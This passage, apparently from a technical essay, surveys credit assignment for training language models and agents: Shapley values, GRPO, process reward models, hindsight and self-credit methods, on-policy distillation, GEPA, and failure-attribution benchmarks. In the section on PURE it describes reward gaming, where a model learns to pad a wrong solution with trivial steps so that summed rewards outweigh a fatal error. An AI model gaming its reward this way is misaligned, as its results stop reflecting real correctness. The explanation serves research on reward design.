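|---|---|---|---|
| Programmer, tester 1, tester 2 | 40 | 60 | 0 |
| Programmer, tester 2, tester 1 | 40 | 0 | 60 |
| Each of the four orders that start with a tester | 100 | 0 | 0 |
| **Shapley value (average of all six)** | **80** | **10** | **10** |

The shares always add up to the team's score, and members who contribute equally get equal shares. In general, for a set $N$ of $n$ members and a score $v(S)$ for each possible group $S$,

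$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \subseteq N \setminus \{i\}} \frac{|S|!\,(n-|S|-1)!}{n!}\,\bigl(v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S)\bigr)$$

The fraction is the share of orders in which exactly the members of $S$ join before $i$.

A fair division isn't always a good training signal. Suppose tester 1 learns to write mediocre programs, so that any group with her but without the programmer scores 30. Her Shapley value rises from 10 to 25, though the full team still scores 100 and her difference reward stays at zero. Neither measure shows whether more of a contribution would help, because both compare having a part with having none of it. A commenter on Demski's essay remarked that he would die without his blood but wouldn't benefit from having more of it. A derivative measures the effect of having a little more.

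Computing exact Shapley values also requires a score for each of the $2^n$ possible groups, counting the empty one: 8 for three members, 1,024 for ten and about a million for twenty. The usual shortcut is to draw some orders at random, add the members one by one in each, and average the change in score that each member brings. For twenty members, 100 random orders take about 2,000 evaluations. The estimate is unbiased, and its typical error is inversely proportional to the square root of the number of orders. In the example, a tester's contribution is 60 in one order out of six and zero in the rest, so an estimate from 100 random orders would typically be within about 2 points of her true value of 10. If the score varies from run to run, each group needs several runs.

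For teams of language models, even this can take too much computation. *Who Deserves the Reward?* (2026) calls the full calculation intractable and presents SHARP, a method named after Shapley, for a planner that hands out tasks to workers. SHARP credits each worker with the result minus the result when that worker's contribution is masked. This is a difference reward, and it would give both testers zero. SHARP averaged 32.6% on four sets of research questions, compared with 30.8% for the best rival that gave all agents the same reward. SHARP also rewarded valid tool calls, so better credit assignment may not explain the whole gain.

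*Counterfactual Credit Policy Optimization for Multi-Agent Collaboration* (Li, Tian and colleagues, 2026) studies a team of two, a "thinker" that writes out reasoning and a "solver" that gives the answer. The thinker's credit was the team's result minus the solver's result when working alone. In the main comparison, this method beat a shared reward by 1 to 2.2 percentage points for all four models on the type of maths problem used in training. Results on other tests were mixed. On one small competition set, one model did 15 points better than with a shared reward and another did 12.5 points worse. The method also needed more runs than the shared reward.

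Demski pointed out that his argument also applies to Shapley values, because calculating them requires knowing how the team would have done without each member. If the team can't run again, a model has to estimate this. Some recent methods use a language model for this purpose. In LLM-MCA, one of the methods that *From Reasoning to Agentic* describes, a language model reads the team's whole conversation, judges what each agent contributed and turns the judgement into a reward. In another, QLLM, a language model writes the program that divides the credit.

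## Credit assignment in training language models

When a language model solves a maths problem, each token it writes is an action and the whole solution is an episode. In the early 2020s, the reward usually came from a second model trained to predict which answers people prefer. Much of the training since then has instead used answers that a program can check. The program compares the model's final number with the known solution, or runs the model's code against tests, and returns 1 or 0. This outcome reward is usually accurate, but it is a single score for everything the model wrote.

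PPO, the standard algorithm for training on human preferences, uses a critic and generalized advantage estimation to divide such a score among the tokens. But the critic is often as large as the language model, and it has to predict success from unfinished reasoning that may run to thousands of tokens. *From Reasoning to Agentic* calls training an accurate critic notoriously difficult.

### GRPO

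*Group relative policy optimization* (GRPO), which researchers at the Chinese company DeepSeek introduced in 2024, does without a critic. The model makes a group of $G$ attempts at the same problem, and the advantage of each attempt is its score minus the group's mean:

$$\hat{A}_i = R_i - \frac{1}{G}\sum_{j=1}^{G} R_j$$

Every token in attempt $i$ gets this same advantage. GRPO is therefore close to REINFORCE with a separate baseline for each problem. It also uses a rule from PPO that limits how far one update can move the policy.

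Suppose the model tries a problem eight times and succeeds twice. The mean score is 0.25, so every token in the two successful attempts gets an advantage of $+0.75$ and every token in the six failures gets $-0.25$. Many versions also divide by the standard deviation of the group's scores, here 0.43, which changes the advantages to $+1.73$ and $-0.58$. With only one success in eight, the successful attempt would get $+2.65$. Dividing by the standard deviation gives extra weight to rare successes on hard problems and to rare failures on easy ones.

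If all eight attempts succeed or all eight fail, each score equals the mean and every advantage is zero. The model learns nothing from the group, although the group used as much computation as any other. This happens in fewer than 1% of groups when the success rate is 50%, in 43% when it is 10% or 90%, and in 92% when it is 1% or 99%.

A baseline is supposed to be independent of the action it judges, but the group's mean includes the attempt's own score. Without the division by the standard deviation, this does no harm, because

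$$R_i - \frac{1}{G}\sum_{j} R_j = \frac{G-1}{G}\left(R_i - \text{mean of the other scores}\right)$$

In the example, a successful attempt scores $6/7$ above the mean of the other seven. Including the attempt's own score in the mean reduces this difference to $\tfrac{7}{8} \times \tfrac{6}{7} = 0.75$. The only effect is to make every update an eighth smaller.

### Why one advantage works better for mathematics than for agents

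An *agent* in this setting is a language model that acts in several turns, each consisting of a response from the model and a reply from a website, a program or some other environment. *From Reasoning to Agentic* gives rough figures for the length of an attempt at different tasks:

| Task | Turns | Tokens | Decision points |
|---|---|---|---|
| School-level maths (GSM8K) | 1 | 200–800 | 3–10 |
| Competition maths (AIME) | 1 | 10,000–30,000+ | 20–100 |
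| Simulated housework and shopping (ALFWorld, WebShop) | 5–20 | 5,000–30,000 | 5–20 |
| Web navigation (WebArena) | 10–30 | 30,000–100,000 | 10–30 |
| Fixing software (SWE-bench) | 20–100+ | 100,000–500,000+ | 20–100+ |

The last column helps to explain why GRPO works at all. A solution to a school-level problem may contain 500 tokens, but most of them follow almost automatically from about ten decisions, such as which equation to set up. The number of attempts needed therefore depends more on the number of decisions than on the number of tokens, and attempts take little enough compute that GRPO can sample enough of them for undeserved credit to average out.

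By these figures, a hard competition problem involves about as many decisions as a software task, so the number of decisions can't fully explain why GRPO struggles with agents. An important difference is the number of tokens each attempt uses. In one reported set-up, software agents averaged 64 turns and 131,000 tokens, so a group of eight attempts uses about a million tokens and yields at most eight bits of information. Eight attempts at a school-level problem use about 4,000 tokens.

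Agents also face noise that maths problems do not. If a web page fails to load and the task fails as a result, GRPO penalises the agent's actions. An agent's actions also vary more in importance. If an agent edits the wrong file at turn 3 and then spends 60 turns competently testing and documenting the change, GRPO discourages the mistake and the competent work equally. RAGEN, a 2025 study of agent training described in the survey, found that under such feedback agents can fall into an "echo trap", in which they keep repeating the same actions.

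The survey says that the signal-to-noise ratio for each action is roughly 100 times worse with 100 turns than with one, but it later rejects any universal multiplier, which seems right. Even in the simple additive example, going from one decision to 100 makes the ratio ten times worse, while the number of episodes needed increases by a factor of 100.

### Measuring progress inside a solution

VinePPO, a 2024 method, estimates the value of a partial solution by having the model write $K$ new continuations from that point and taking the share that reach the right answer. If four of eight continuations succeed from the point before a step and one of eight succeeds from the point after it, the step has lowered the estimated chance of success from 0.5 to 0.125, and the learner can credit it with the change of $-0.375$. The learner can also subtract the estimated value from the final result of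 the original attempt, which is the formula *From Reasoning to Agentic* gives.

VinePPO estimates the chance of success by sampling continuations instead of training a critic, so it avoids a critic's systematic errors, but its estimates are noisy. With eight continuations and a true chance of 50%, the typical error is about 18 percentage points, though such errors average out over many attempts. The survey reports that VinePPO did better than PPO with a learned critic on school-level and competition maths.

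Like other reruns, the continuations take a lot of computation. Checking $n$ steps with $K$ continuations each takes about $nK/2$ times as many tokens as the original attempt. With eight continuations per step, that is 40 times as many for a ten-step solution and 200 times as many for a 50-step competition solution.

A *process reward model* reduces this computation by learning from the continuations to read a solution and score each step. It is separate from the model that writes the solution. People labelled the steps for some early versions by hand, which was expensive. Math-Shepherd automated the labelling by sampling several continuations from each step and marking the step as correct if enough of them reached the right answer. OmegaPRM used a divide-and-conquer search to reduce the number of continuations. For example, if a 64-step solution contains one fatal error, repeatedly halving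 the section that contains it locates the error in six tests instead of 64.

Once trained, the process reward model can score a new solution without any continuations. But its training labels show whether the model that wrote the continuations could still succeed after a step, which is not quite the same as whether the step is right. A mistaken step gets a good label if that model usually corrects the mistake, and an insightful step gets a bad label if the model can't follow it up.

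The way a learner combines the scores matters as well. In the usual approach, the value of a partial solution is the expected sum of the scores still to come. PURE, a 2025 method, replaces the sum with the lowest score:

$$V(s_t) = \mathbb{E}\left[\min_{t' \geq t} r_{t'}\right]$$

where $r_{t'}$ is the process reward for step $t'$. These three solutions show the difference:

| Solution | Step scores | Sum | Lowest |
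|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 0.8, 0.8, 0.8 | 2.4 | 0.8 |
| Wrong | 0.9, 0.1, 0.9 | 1.9 | 0.1 |
| Wrong, with five trivial steps added | 0.9, 0.1, 0.9, then 0.9 five times | 6.4 | 0.1 |

When step rewards are summed, a model can more than make up for a fatal error by restating the problem five times. Reinforcement learning will train the model to do this, because each restatement reliably increases the reward. Under PURE's rule, extra steps can never raise the value of a solution, and one bad step lowers the value of every step that leads to it. This fits mathematics, where one false step invalidates a proof.

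Crediting only changes in the estimated chance of success, as temporal-difference learning does, would also prevent this padding. PURE still depends on the accuracy of the process reward model. If that model wrongly gives one step a low score, PURE treats a good solution as a bad one. A solution that leaves out the difficult step may also contain no step that deserves a low score.

### Comparing agents' steps

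These methods are harder to use with agents. Restoring a software task to an earlier turn can take seconds or minutes. Many steps also can't be checked in isolation. For example, whether a search query was good depends on what the search returns. AgentPRM therefore trains its step scores by temporal-difference learning instead of continuations, and according to *From Reasoning to Agentic* it reports needing an eighth of the samples. *The Horizon Gap* (Chen, Wang and Qu, 2026) surveyed 1,547 papers on long tasks and found that, in both training and evaluation, a single pass/fail result is less informative as tasks get longer, so researchers construct signals for individual steps.

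GRPO's group of attempts already contains some information about individual steps. GiGPO, a 2025 method, finds points where several attempts reached the same observation. Suppose three attempts at a household task reach the same closed fridge. Two open it and later succeed, while the third walks away and fails. The mean result from this point is 0.67, so (ignoring discounting) opening the fridge gets an advantage of $+0.33$ and walking away gets $-0.67$. GiGPO makes this comparison using existing attempts, while VinePPO has to generate new continuations.

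However, the groups at each step can be very small, and two attempts with the same observation may have different histories. One agent at the fridge may already be holding the item it needs. *Granularity-Adaptive Credit Assignment for Long-Horizon LLM Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) presents GACA, which mixes GiGPO's step-level advantage $A^S_t$ with the advantage of the whole episode, $A^E_t$:

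$$A_t = (1-\lambda_t)\,A^E_t + \lambda_t\,A^S_t, \qquad \lambda_t = \min\{0.5 + 0.25\,c_t,\ 1\}$$

$c_t$ measures how improbable the model's response at step $t$ was under its own predictions, relative to the average for that attempt. An average response has $c_t = 1$, which gives the step-level comparison 75% of the weight. A response twice as surprising ($c_t = 2$) gets only step-level credit. The idea is that comparing alternatives teaches the model little when it is nearly certain what to do, but an uncertain choice may be where the attempts diverged. In a check on 64 situations, independently sampled responses led to different actions 18% of the time in the more surprising situations and 10% of the time in the others.

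GACA's calculation takes only 0.09 seconds of a training iteration that lasts about 372 seconds, because the learner has already computed the probabilities.

### Judging actions in hindsight

*Hindsight Credit Assignment for Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Tan, Yang and colleagues, 2026) introduced HCAPO, which uses the agent itself to estimate which actions mattered. HCAPO adds the successful outcome to the prompt and measures the probability the model then assigns to each action. It takes the typical probability of the action's tokens, raises it to the power $1/5$ to reduce extreme differences, and divides the result by the average for the whole attempt. If the typical probabilities of four actions are 0.9, 0.9, 0.9 and 0.3, the ratios are 1.05 for the first three and 0.84 for the last. HCAPO keeps every ratio between 0.8 and 1.2 and multiplies it by the discounted reward. It then compares the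 result with those of other steps in the group to get a second advantage, which it adds to GRPO's.

HCAPO divides by the average for the attempt, whereas the original hindsight method divided by the action's probability before the outcome. The average is easier to calculate, but the resulting ratio loses some of its original meaning. A routine action that the model would have taken anyway, such as clicking "next", can get extra credit just for being predictable. The model's hindsight judgements are also not experimental results, so they need to be checked against real reruns, as other predicted counterfactuals do.

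The discount may matter more than the hindsight. HCAPO multiplies the reward by 0.95 for each step that remains, so an action 20 steps before the end gets 36% of it, whereas the hindsight ratio can change the credit by at most 20% either way. If the comparison covers all steps in the group, as Tan and colleagues' analysis assumes, most of the difference due to the discount remains. They tested different weights for the whole second advantage, and the smaller model's success on ALFWorld rose from 72.8% with no weight to 87.0% with the full weight, but this test does not separate the effect of hindsight from the effect of the discount. The discount could also partly explain why agents trained with HCAPO finished their shopping in about 5.8 steps instead of 7.8.

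Both papers used ALFWorld, in which an agent carries out household tasks described in text, and WebShop, in which it finds and buys a product on a simulated website. They trained versions of the open model Qwen2.5 with 1.5 billion and 7 billion weights. The table shows success rates:

| Method | ALFWorld, 1.5B | ALFWorld, 7B | WebShop, 1.5B | WebShop, 7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 72.8% | 77.6% | 56.8% | 66.1% |
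| GiGPO | 86.7% | 90.8% | 65.0–67.4% | 72.8–75.2% |
| HCAPO | 87.0% | 91.4% | 68.5% | 73.8% |
| GACA | 96.9% | 98.2% | 81.0% | 83.6% |

HCAPO scores much higher than GRPO, but its lead over GiGPO on ALFWorld is within the variation between runs. GiGPO's WebShop score differs between the two papers, and with the larger model the higher figure is better than HCAPO's. With that model, HCAPO's ALFWorld score rose to 96.9% when Tan and colleagues averaged each step's value with the next step's. The model had rated cleaning an object as useful but undervalued walking to it, and the averaging passed some of the credit back to the walking step. Averaging made almost no difference with the smaller model. The hindsight calculation took only 8.3% of the training time, because the model reads its earlier actions without having to write new ones.

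### Letting the agent cite its useful steps

Answering research questions on the web takes more steps than these simulated tasks, and the record of an attempt can become too long for the model to read at once. The agent then has to write a summary and continue from it. *Self-Credit* (Yin, Yin and colleagues, 2026) uses these summaries to assign credit. The agent must end each summary by citing the turns whose findings were decisive, usually two to five.

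An agent rewarded for its own citations could learn to cite everything, so Self-Credit compares the citations across 16 attempts at the same question. Two searches match if the lists of documents they returned overlap enough, and two page visits match if they opened the same document. Self-Credit then multiplies the GRPO advantage of each cited turn by a weight:

| Which attempts cite a matching turn | Weight in a successful attempt | Weight in a failed attempt |
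|---|---|---|
| Two or more successful ones, no failed ones | 2.5 | – |
| Both successful and failed ones | 1 | 1 |
| Two or more failed ones, no successful ones | – | 1.5, falling to 1 during training |
| Only this attempt | 1.5 | 1 |

Turns that the agent doesn't cite keep a weight of 1. If three successful attempts and no failed ones cite the search that found a singer's birthplace, that search gets two and a half times the usual credit.

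The main test was BrowseComp-Plus, a set of difficult questions about a fixed collection of documents. A model with 8 billion weights answered 3.6% of them before training, 27.7% after GRPO and 40.6% after Self-Credit. For a model with 32 billion weights, the scores were 10.8%, 33.3% and 47.0%. Some of the gain over GRPO comes from the summaries, which let the agent work for three or four times as many turns. SUPO is a fairer comparison because it also uses summaries but gives every turn the same credit. The two models scored 32.1% and 36.9% after SUPO, so better credit assignment seems to add roughly 8 to 10 points. This estimate is uncertain because the test had only 83 questions, which makes each one worth 1.2 points.

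The smaller model's improvement required both the agent's citations and the comparison between attempts. When Yin and colleagues raised the credit of all cited turns in successful attempts without comparing attempts, the model scored 28.9%, less than with SUPO. When they kept the comparison but replaced the agent's citations with random ones, it scored 32.5%.

GACA, HCAPO and Self-Credit give no positive credit to a good step in a failed attempt. Self-Credit's weights change the size of an advantage but never its sign. HCAPO multiplies its hindsight ratio by a reward of zero. GACA compares the step's result, also zero, with a mean that is at least zero (ignoring small penalties for invalid actions). These methods can still work on average, because good steps appear more often in successful attempts. But on a hard task where 99% of attempts fail, VinePPO could learn from a step that raised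 the chance of success even if the attempt later failed, while these methods would need a successful attempt.

### How far to trust the comparisons

The gains in these papers are not all due to credit assignment. As a control, GACA's researchers also trained the 1.5-billion-weight model with credit for the whole episode only, which is nearly the same as GRPO. It reached 85.9% on ALFWorld, 13 points above the GRPO score they quote from an earlier paper. They trained for 300 updates, twice as many as HCAPO, and picked the checkpoint with the best evaluation score. GACA's gain is 11 points over this control, compared with 24 over the quoted GRPO score.

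The other controls are more convincing. The best fixed mixture of the two advantages scored 93.1%, compared with 96.9% for GACA. Shuffling the surprise scores among the steps of each attempt lowered success to 88.5%, which suggests that it matters which steps get step-level credit. But GACA's score is an average over three tests of one trained model, so it does not show how much results might vary between training runs.

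Wang, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Co-Evolution of Policy and Internal Reward for Language Agents*, give another reason for caution. With GRPO, they got 83.6% on ALFWorld from the same 7-billion-weight model that scores 77.6% in the table. In their own method, the agent writes a short assessment of its progress before each action. A positive assessment adds 0.1 to the reward for the attempt, and a negative one subtracts 0.1. The full method reached 95.3%, but writing the assessments without using them as rewards gave 92.2%, so about three quarters of the improvement over GRPO came from having the agent think about its progress before acting.

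A method that works well in one environment can also do poorly in another. GiGPO beats GRPO by 13 points on ALFWorld with the 7-billion-weight model. But when Yin and colleagues trained a small model for open-ended research, GiGPO scored 13.3% on GAIA, a set of questions that require browsing and tools, while GRPO scored 34.3% and Self-Credit scored 39.2%. They point out that exact situations rarely repeat in open-ended environments, which leaves GiGPO with little to compare.

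All of these experiments are small. HCAPO's household agents trained on about 19,000 attempts, Self-Credit's question-answering agents on about 29,000, and GACA's smaller household agent on about 38,000. DeepSeek-R1-Zero, from early 2025, trained on 5.3 million, about 140 to 280 times as many. The largest agent model has 32 billion weights. The gains from finer credit might shrink with more attempts, because errors in crude credit have more chance to average out. They might also grow if the extra training goes into much longer tasks. Self-Credit's lead over GRPO stayed about the same from 8 to 32 billion weights, at 13 to 14 points, but this range is too narrow to show how the gains change with scale.

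*From Reasoning to Agentic* examined how 42 papers on credit assignment for language models tested their methods. Forty compared their method with one that gives credit to the whole attempt, and 39 tested the contribution of the credit assignment component separately. But only 19 fully matched the model, data and computing budget, while 21 matched them partly. Only 21 gave a figure for the extra computation. Ten repeated the training to see how much the results varied, and 21 reported no measure of uncertainty. The 42 papers are not a random sample of the field. The survey does not rank the methods by their scores, because the experiments differ too much.

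Unequal budgets matter most for methods that use extra computation to assign credit. In the ten-step example, VinePPO uses as many tokens on one attempt as GRPO would use on 41, so a fair test would give GRPO 41 attempts for each VinePPO attempt. According to the survey, no paper has systematically worked out whether it is better to use a fixed budget for more attempts or for more precise credit. It conjectures that more attempts may be better for short reasoning problems, and that more precise credit is likely to be worth the extra computation in long agent tasks.

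## Feedback on each step from teachers and from reflection

Thinking Machines' *On-Policy Distillation* explains a way of training language models that grades every token they produce. It compares this to having a strong chess player grade every move in a learner's own games. That would help the learner more than playing without a coach, where she finds out only who won, or watching a grandmaster, who rarely gets into the positions she does.

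### A teacher that grades every token

In *on-policy distillation*, the model in training (the student) writes its own solution to a problem. A stronger model (the teacher) then reads the solution, and the learner calculates how likely the teacher would have been to write each token at that point. The advantage of a token is

$$\hat{A}_t = \log \pi_T(y_t \mid x, y_{<t}) - \log \pi_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$$

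where $x$ is the problem, $y_t$ is the token, $y_{<t}$ is the solution up to that point, $\pi_\theta$ is the student and $\pi_T$ is the teacher. Suppose the student wrote a token that it had given a probability of 0.5. If the teacher gives the same token 0.05, the advantage is $\log 0.1 = -2.3$. If the teacher gives it 0.8, the advantage is $+0.47$.

The average of this advantage over all the tokens the student might write next is minus the *reverse KL divergence*,

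$$\mathrm{KL}(\pi_\theta \,\|\, \pi_T) = \sum_y \pi_\theta(y)\,\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y)}{\pi_T(y)}$$

which is zero only when the two models give every token the same probability. Training therefore pulls the student towards what the teacher would do in the situations that the student gets itself into.

The teacher doesn't have to write anything, so grading takes little computation. It can also grade an unfinished solution. Each token is credited only with its own grade, not with the grades of later tokens, which amounts to a discount factor of zero. Thinking Machines tried higher discount factors and found no improvement.

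In one example, the student treated a question about ice cubes in a frying pan as arithmetic, when the right answer was zero because the ice cubes melt. The teacher's grades penalised the tokens that began the misleading phrases, but not the wrong answer at the end, which followed from the earlier text. GRPO would have penalised all of these tokens equally. However, the grades measure agreement with the teacher, which is only a proxy for contribution to success, so a good token gets a bad grade if the teacher would not have chosen it.

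### What the comparison with reinforcement learning measured

In October 2025, Thinking Machines reported that on-policy distillation took 9 to 30 times less compute than further training on worked solutions, but it measured the compute only for distillation and estimated it for the further training. The company first trained a model with 8 billion weights on 400,000 worked solutions, which brought it to 60% on the 2024 AIME, a mathematics competition. On-policy distillation then raised the score to 70% in about 150 updates. The company extrapolated from its own results that the model would have needed about 2 million worked solutions to reach 70% without distillation. The reduction is 9 times if those solutions already exist and 30 times if the compute for generating them is included.

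The reinforcement learning baseline came from the Qwen3 technical report, in which a similar model reached 67.6% after 17,920 GPU hours. Thinking Machines estimated that this took about as much compute as training on the 2 million solutions, given some assumptions about how the Qwen team had trained. The Qwen report also includes a more direct comparison, in which on-policy distillation reached 74.4% in 1,800 GPU hours, about a tenth as many.

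Thinking Machines compared reinforcement learning with distillation in a second experiment. It trained a base model by reinforcement learning for 70 updates, then used the result to teach a fresh copy of the same base model. The copy matched its teacher in fewer than 10 updates. The company estimated that distillation used 50 to 100 times less computation, partly because it could use shorter attempts and smaller batches. But reinforcement learning had produced the teacher, so the two stages together used more computation than reinforcement learning alone.

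The experiment still helps show how reinforcement learning uses computation. Both runs started from the same weights and reached the same level, so the first must have used most of its computation to find out what to change, and little to make the change. Thinking Machines calls the process of finding out what to change "search", which includes trying things out and assigning credit. The experiment can't separate the two, because the teacher supplies the results of both.

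Xu, Sang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond GRPO and On-Policy Distillation*, tested how much depends on the teacher's own training. Their student, a model with 1.7 billion weights, scored 75.9% on a set of maths problems when trained with GRPO alone. When they instead applied reinforcement learning to a teacher with 8 billion weights and then distilled it into the student, the student scored 79.3%. With the same teacher but no reinforcement learning, the student scored 7.8 points lower, at about 71.5%, which is worse than with GRPO alone. The same ordering held for two other pairs of models. So a teacher's per-token grades help when the teacher has learned from outcomes, and being larger isn't enough. This is a problem for the strongest model in existence, which has no better model to learn from.

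### Self-distillation

A model might still be able to teach itself if it can see the answer. Zhao, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Distilled Reasoner*, used one model in both roles. As the student, it sees only the problem. As the teacher, it also sees a reference solution $y^*$, with an instruction to understand it and then solve the problem in its own way. The student writes a solution $\hat{y}$, and training reduces

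$$\mathcal{L}(\theta) = \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{n} D\Big(p_{\theta_0}(\cdot \mid x, y^*, \hat{y}_{<n}) \,\Big\|\, p_\theta(\cdot \mid x, \hat{y}_{<n})\Big)\right]$$

where $D$ is a measure of the difference between two sets of probabilities, and $\theta_0$ are the model's weights before training. Keeping the teacher's weights fixed made the training more stable. The idea is that explaining a known solution is easier than finding one.

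A simpler version grades only the tokens the student wrote, using the same formula as on-policy distillation. Each token's grade is the logarithm of a ratio much like the one in hindsight credit assignment, which compares an action's probability with and without knowledge of the result. By Bayes' rule, if the model's probabilities were consistent with one another, the grade would equal how much that token changes the log-probability of the reference solution. This suggests that a student on a correct but different route could get bad grades for departing from the reference solution.

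The table shows average accuracy on four sets of competition problems:

| Weights | Before training | GRPO | Self-distillation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.7 billion | 28.8% | 30.5% | 30.0% |
| 4 billion | 48.3% | 49.6% | 50.4% |
| 8 billion | 50.0% | 51.3% | 52.2% |

Zhao and colleagues conclude that self-distillation matches GRPO without significantly beating it. It reached this level with 8 to 12 times fewer generated tokens, because it needed one attempt at each problem instead of eight and stopped each attempt after 1,024 tokens. A competition solution can run to more than 10,000 tokens, so the student usually got its grades long before it reached an answer. The smallest model gained less from self-distillation than from GRPO, perhaps because it couldn't make good use of the reference solution.

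These gains are small for any method. They are also harder to interpret because, as the researchers later found, the teacher's prompt had put the model into its "thinking" format and the student's prompt had not. The student may have learned from this difference in format as well as from the solution the teacher could see.

### When the teacher is wrong

A teacher can be confidently wrong. *Verify Before You Distill* (AllSpark Team, 2026) tested teachers on 2,400 problems per subject, with ten attempts at each problem. On problems that a teacher failed in more than half of its attempts, its most confident answer was wrong 61% of the time for mathematics and 84% for code. For code, the teacher's confidence was almost useless for identifying which problems it could solve reliably.

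Their remedy is to test the teacher on each problem first. If at least two of its three attempts are correct, the student learns from the teacher's grades. Otherwise the student learns from its own results through GRPO. This raised the average over seven tests from 54.6% to 56.7% for a student with 4 billion weights, and from 62.4% to 63.5% for one with 35 billion. In the mathematics runs, ignoring unreliable teachers without switching to GRPO gave about half of the gain for the smaller model and very little of it for the larger one, so the switch also mattered. The attempts added little overhead because the teacher's computers had been idle most of the time.

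Akhondzadeh, Lingam and colleagues (2026), in *Reward-Gated On-Policy Distillation*, check each of the student's attempts instead. They compare the probability that the teacher and the student give to the whole attempt, and keep the teacher's grades only if they point in the same direction as the result:

| Student's attempt | Teacher finds it more likely than the student does | Teacher finds it less likely |
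|---|---|---|
| Correct | Learn from the teacher | Ignore the teacher, who would discourage a success |
| Wrong | Ignore the teacher, who would endorse a mistake | Learn from the teacher |

With a limit of about 1,000 tokens per answer, this gate raised a small student's average score from 44.0% to 46.9%. In AllSpark's experiments, the same gate beat ungated distillation by 1.7 points with the smaller student but trailed it by 0.4 points with the larger one.

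Adding the GRPO objective to the teacher's grades is simpler, but it helped only slightly in *Verifiable On-Policy Distillation* (2026). That paper's own method uses the result of each attempt to adjust the teacher's grades. *DiffGate* (2026) uses the results to select failed attempts, and the teacher gives extra guidance on every token in them. All of these methods need a reliable way to check answers, so the student still depends on outcomes, though less than it would without a teacher.

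### Minsky's case for reflection

Minsky's advice to reinforce plans rather than actions requires a learner to examine its own thinking. In a draft of *The Emotion Machine* (2005), he described a child, Carol, who discovers that a spoon is better than a fork for filling a cup, and who happens to frown while using the spoon. She needs some way to avoid crediting the frown for her success. Repetition can be enough in simple cases, but he argued that in more complicated ones a learner has to reflect on its recent thoughts, select the parts that helped, and do "mental experiments" that vary one element at a time.

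Minsky also considered how far back the credit should go. A chess player gains little by memorising the moves of a game she has won, because the same positions are unlikely to come up again. She gains more by working out which of her higher-level decisions led to those positions. He suggested that it is best to credit the earlier choices that led her to select the winning strategy, since these apply to the widest range of problems.

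Minsky had an imaginary student object that this process would never end, since every strategy has some earlier thought behind it. He accepted that there is no clear limit, and supposed that people sometimes go on assigning credit for days without noticing. He also conceded that understanding how one found a solution may be harder than solving the problem. If that is true of language models, a model could be good at a task and still be poor at learning from its own account of how it did it.

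### GEPA's written reflections

*GEPA* (Agrawal, Tan and colleagues, 2025) puts something like Minsky's proposal into practice. It improves a system's written instructions without changing the model's weights. The system may consist of several modules, each with its own prompt, such as one that writes search queries and one that summarises documents. GEPA runs the system on a few tasks and records its reasoning, its tool calls and any comments from the evaluator, such as compiler error messages. A language model analyses this record for what went right or wrong, then rewrites one module's prompt. If the system scores better on the same tasks with the new prompt, GEPA adds this version to a pool and tests it on a larger set of tasks.

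One module began with a single line of instructions for writing a second search query. GEPA replaced this with instructions to look for what the first search missed, since that search usually finds only one of the things the question involves. For example, if the first document gives the population of a small parish but the question is about the wider region, the second query should name the region. This is a lesson about strategy, as Minsky recommended, and it can apply to new questions.

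With a model of 8 billion weights, GEPA raised the average score on six tasks from 45.2% to 54.9%, while GRPO reached 48.9%. GRPO used 24,000 attempts per task, and GEPA used between about 1,800 and 7,100, most of them only to test new prompts. GEPA did better on every task except the 2025 AIME, where GRPO scored 38% and GEPA 32%, perhaps because competition mathematics depends more on skill than on instructions. When Agrawal and colleagues gave GPT-4.1 Mini the prompts written for the smaller model, its average rose by nine points, so much of what GEPA learned must have been about the tasks themselves.

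GEPA's result depends on more than reflection. GEPA chooses which version to improve next from all those with the best score on at least one task. Always improving the version with the best average score instead cut the gain on four of the tasks from 12.4 points to 6.1. On HotpotQA, a set of questions that require several searches, GEPA gained twenty points and GRPO only one, but a better-tuned GRPO run might have narrowed that gap.

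Agrawal and colleagues describe the model's reflection as implicit credit assignment, but GEPA doesn't depend on its accuracy. GEPA rewrites each module in turn, without first working out which one was at fault, and discards any new prompt that fails to improve the score. A mistaken diagnosis therefore wastes a few attempts but does no lasting harm, so GEPA's success is weak evidence that the diagnoses are right.

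### Can a language model find the step that failed?

Zhang, Yin and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?* They collected 184 failures by teams of language-model agents into a benchmark named Who&When. For each failure, experts marked the agent responsible and its decisive error, which is the earliest mistake whose correction would have led to success. They then asked GPT-4o to identify both. Its best accuracy was 53.5% for the agent and 14.2% for the step where the error occurred.

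These averages hide a large difference between short and long logs. One half of the benchmark's design uses automatically generated teams, whose logs have at most ten steps. The other uses a team that people designed by hand, whose logs have up to 130. The table also includes *FALAT* (2026), a method that searches backwards through the dependencies between steps:

| Correct step | Automatically generated teams | Hand-designed team |
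|---|---|---|
| Random guess | 19.1% | 4.2% |
| GPT-4o, reading the whole log at once | 13.0% | 4.4% |
| GPT-4o, reading step by step | 20.4% | 7.9% |
| Claude Sonnet 4, without FALAT | 38.8% | 18.9% |
| Best result with FALAT | 46.0% | 29.1% |

GPT-4o did little better than guessing, and on logs of more than about 90 steps its accuracy was close to zero. In the later results, models did much better but still missed the step in most cases. GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4 date from 2024 and 2025, so these scores probably understate what the best models of late 2026 can do.

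Identifying the agent responsible for a failure is easier than identifying the step, but accuracy on agents can be misleading. *Can Failed Trajectories Reveal Where Agents Go Wrong?* (2026) reports that GPT-4o identified the right agent in 59.8% of the hand-designed team's failures but the right step in only 6.9%. Its reason for choosing the right agent was often wrong.

The three experts found the task hard too. They spent about 84 hours on the labels and were unsure about 15% to 30% of them. They read the logs but didn't rerun the task to see whether a correction would have helped. Who&When Pro, a later benchmark, addresses this by inserting an error into a successful run and keeping the case only if the run then fails. According to *ReCast* (2026), the benchmark contains 12,326 such failures. The cause of each failure is known, but inserted errors can look different from natural ones.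 *Auditing Failure Attribution* (2026) found that surface cues in this benchmark can reveal the answer. On another benchmark, a simple classifier that read one turn at a time tied with GPT-4.1, but only because it did better on inserted errors, which offset its worse results on natural failures.

The position of an error can also be predictable. *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution* (2026) shows that always guessing the first step, or always guessing the last, is a strong strategy on every benchmark it examined, if the right one of the two is chosen for each benchmark. In its airline and retail tasks, the decisive step came on average 98% of the way through the run. Longer tasks may be less predictable. In *TRAJDEBUG* (2026), people labeled 486 failures, including some from software tasks that averaged 120 steps, and the critical errors often came in the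 middle or later.

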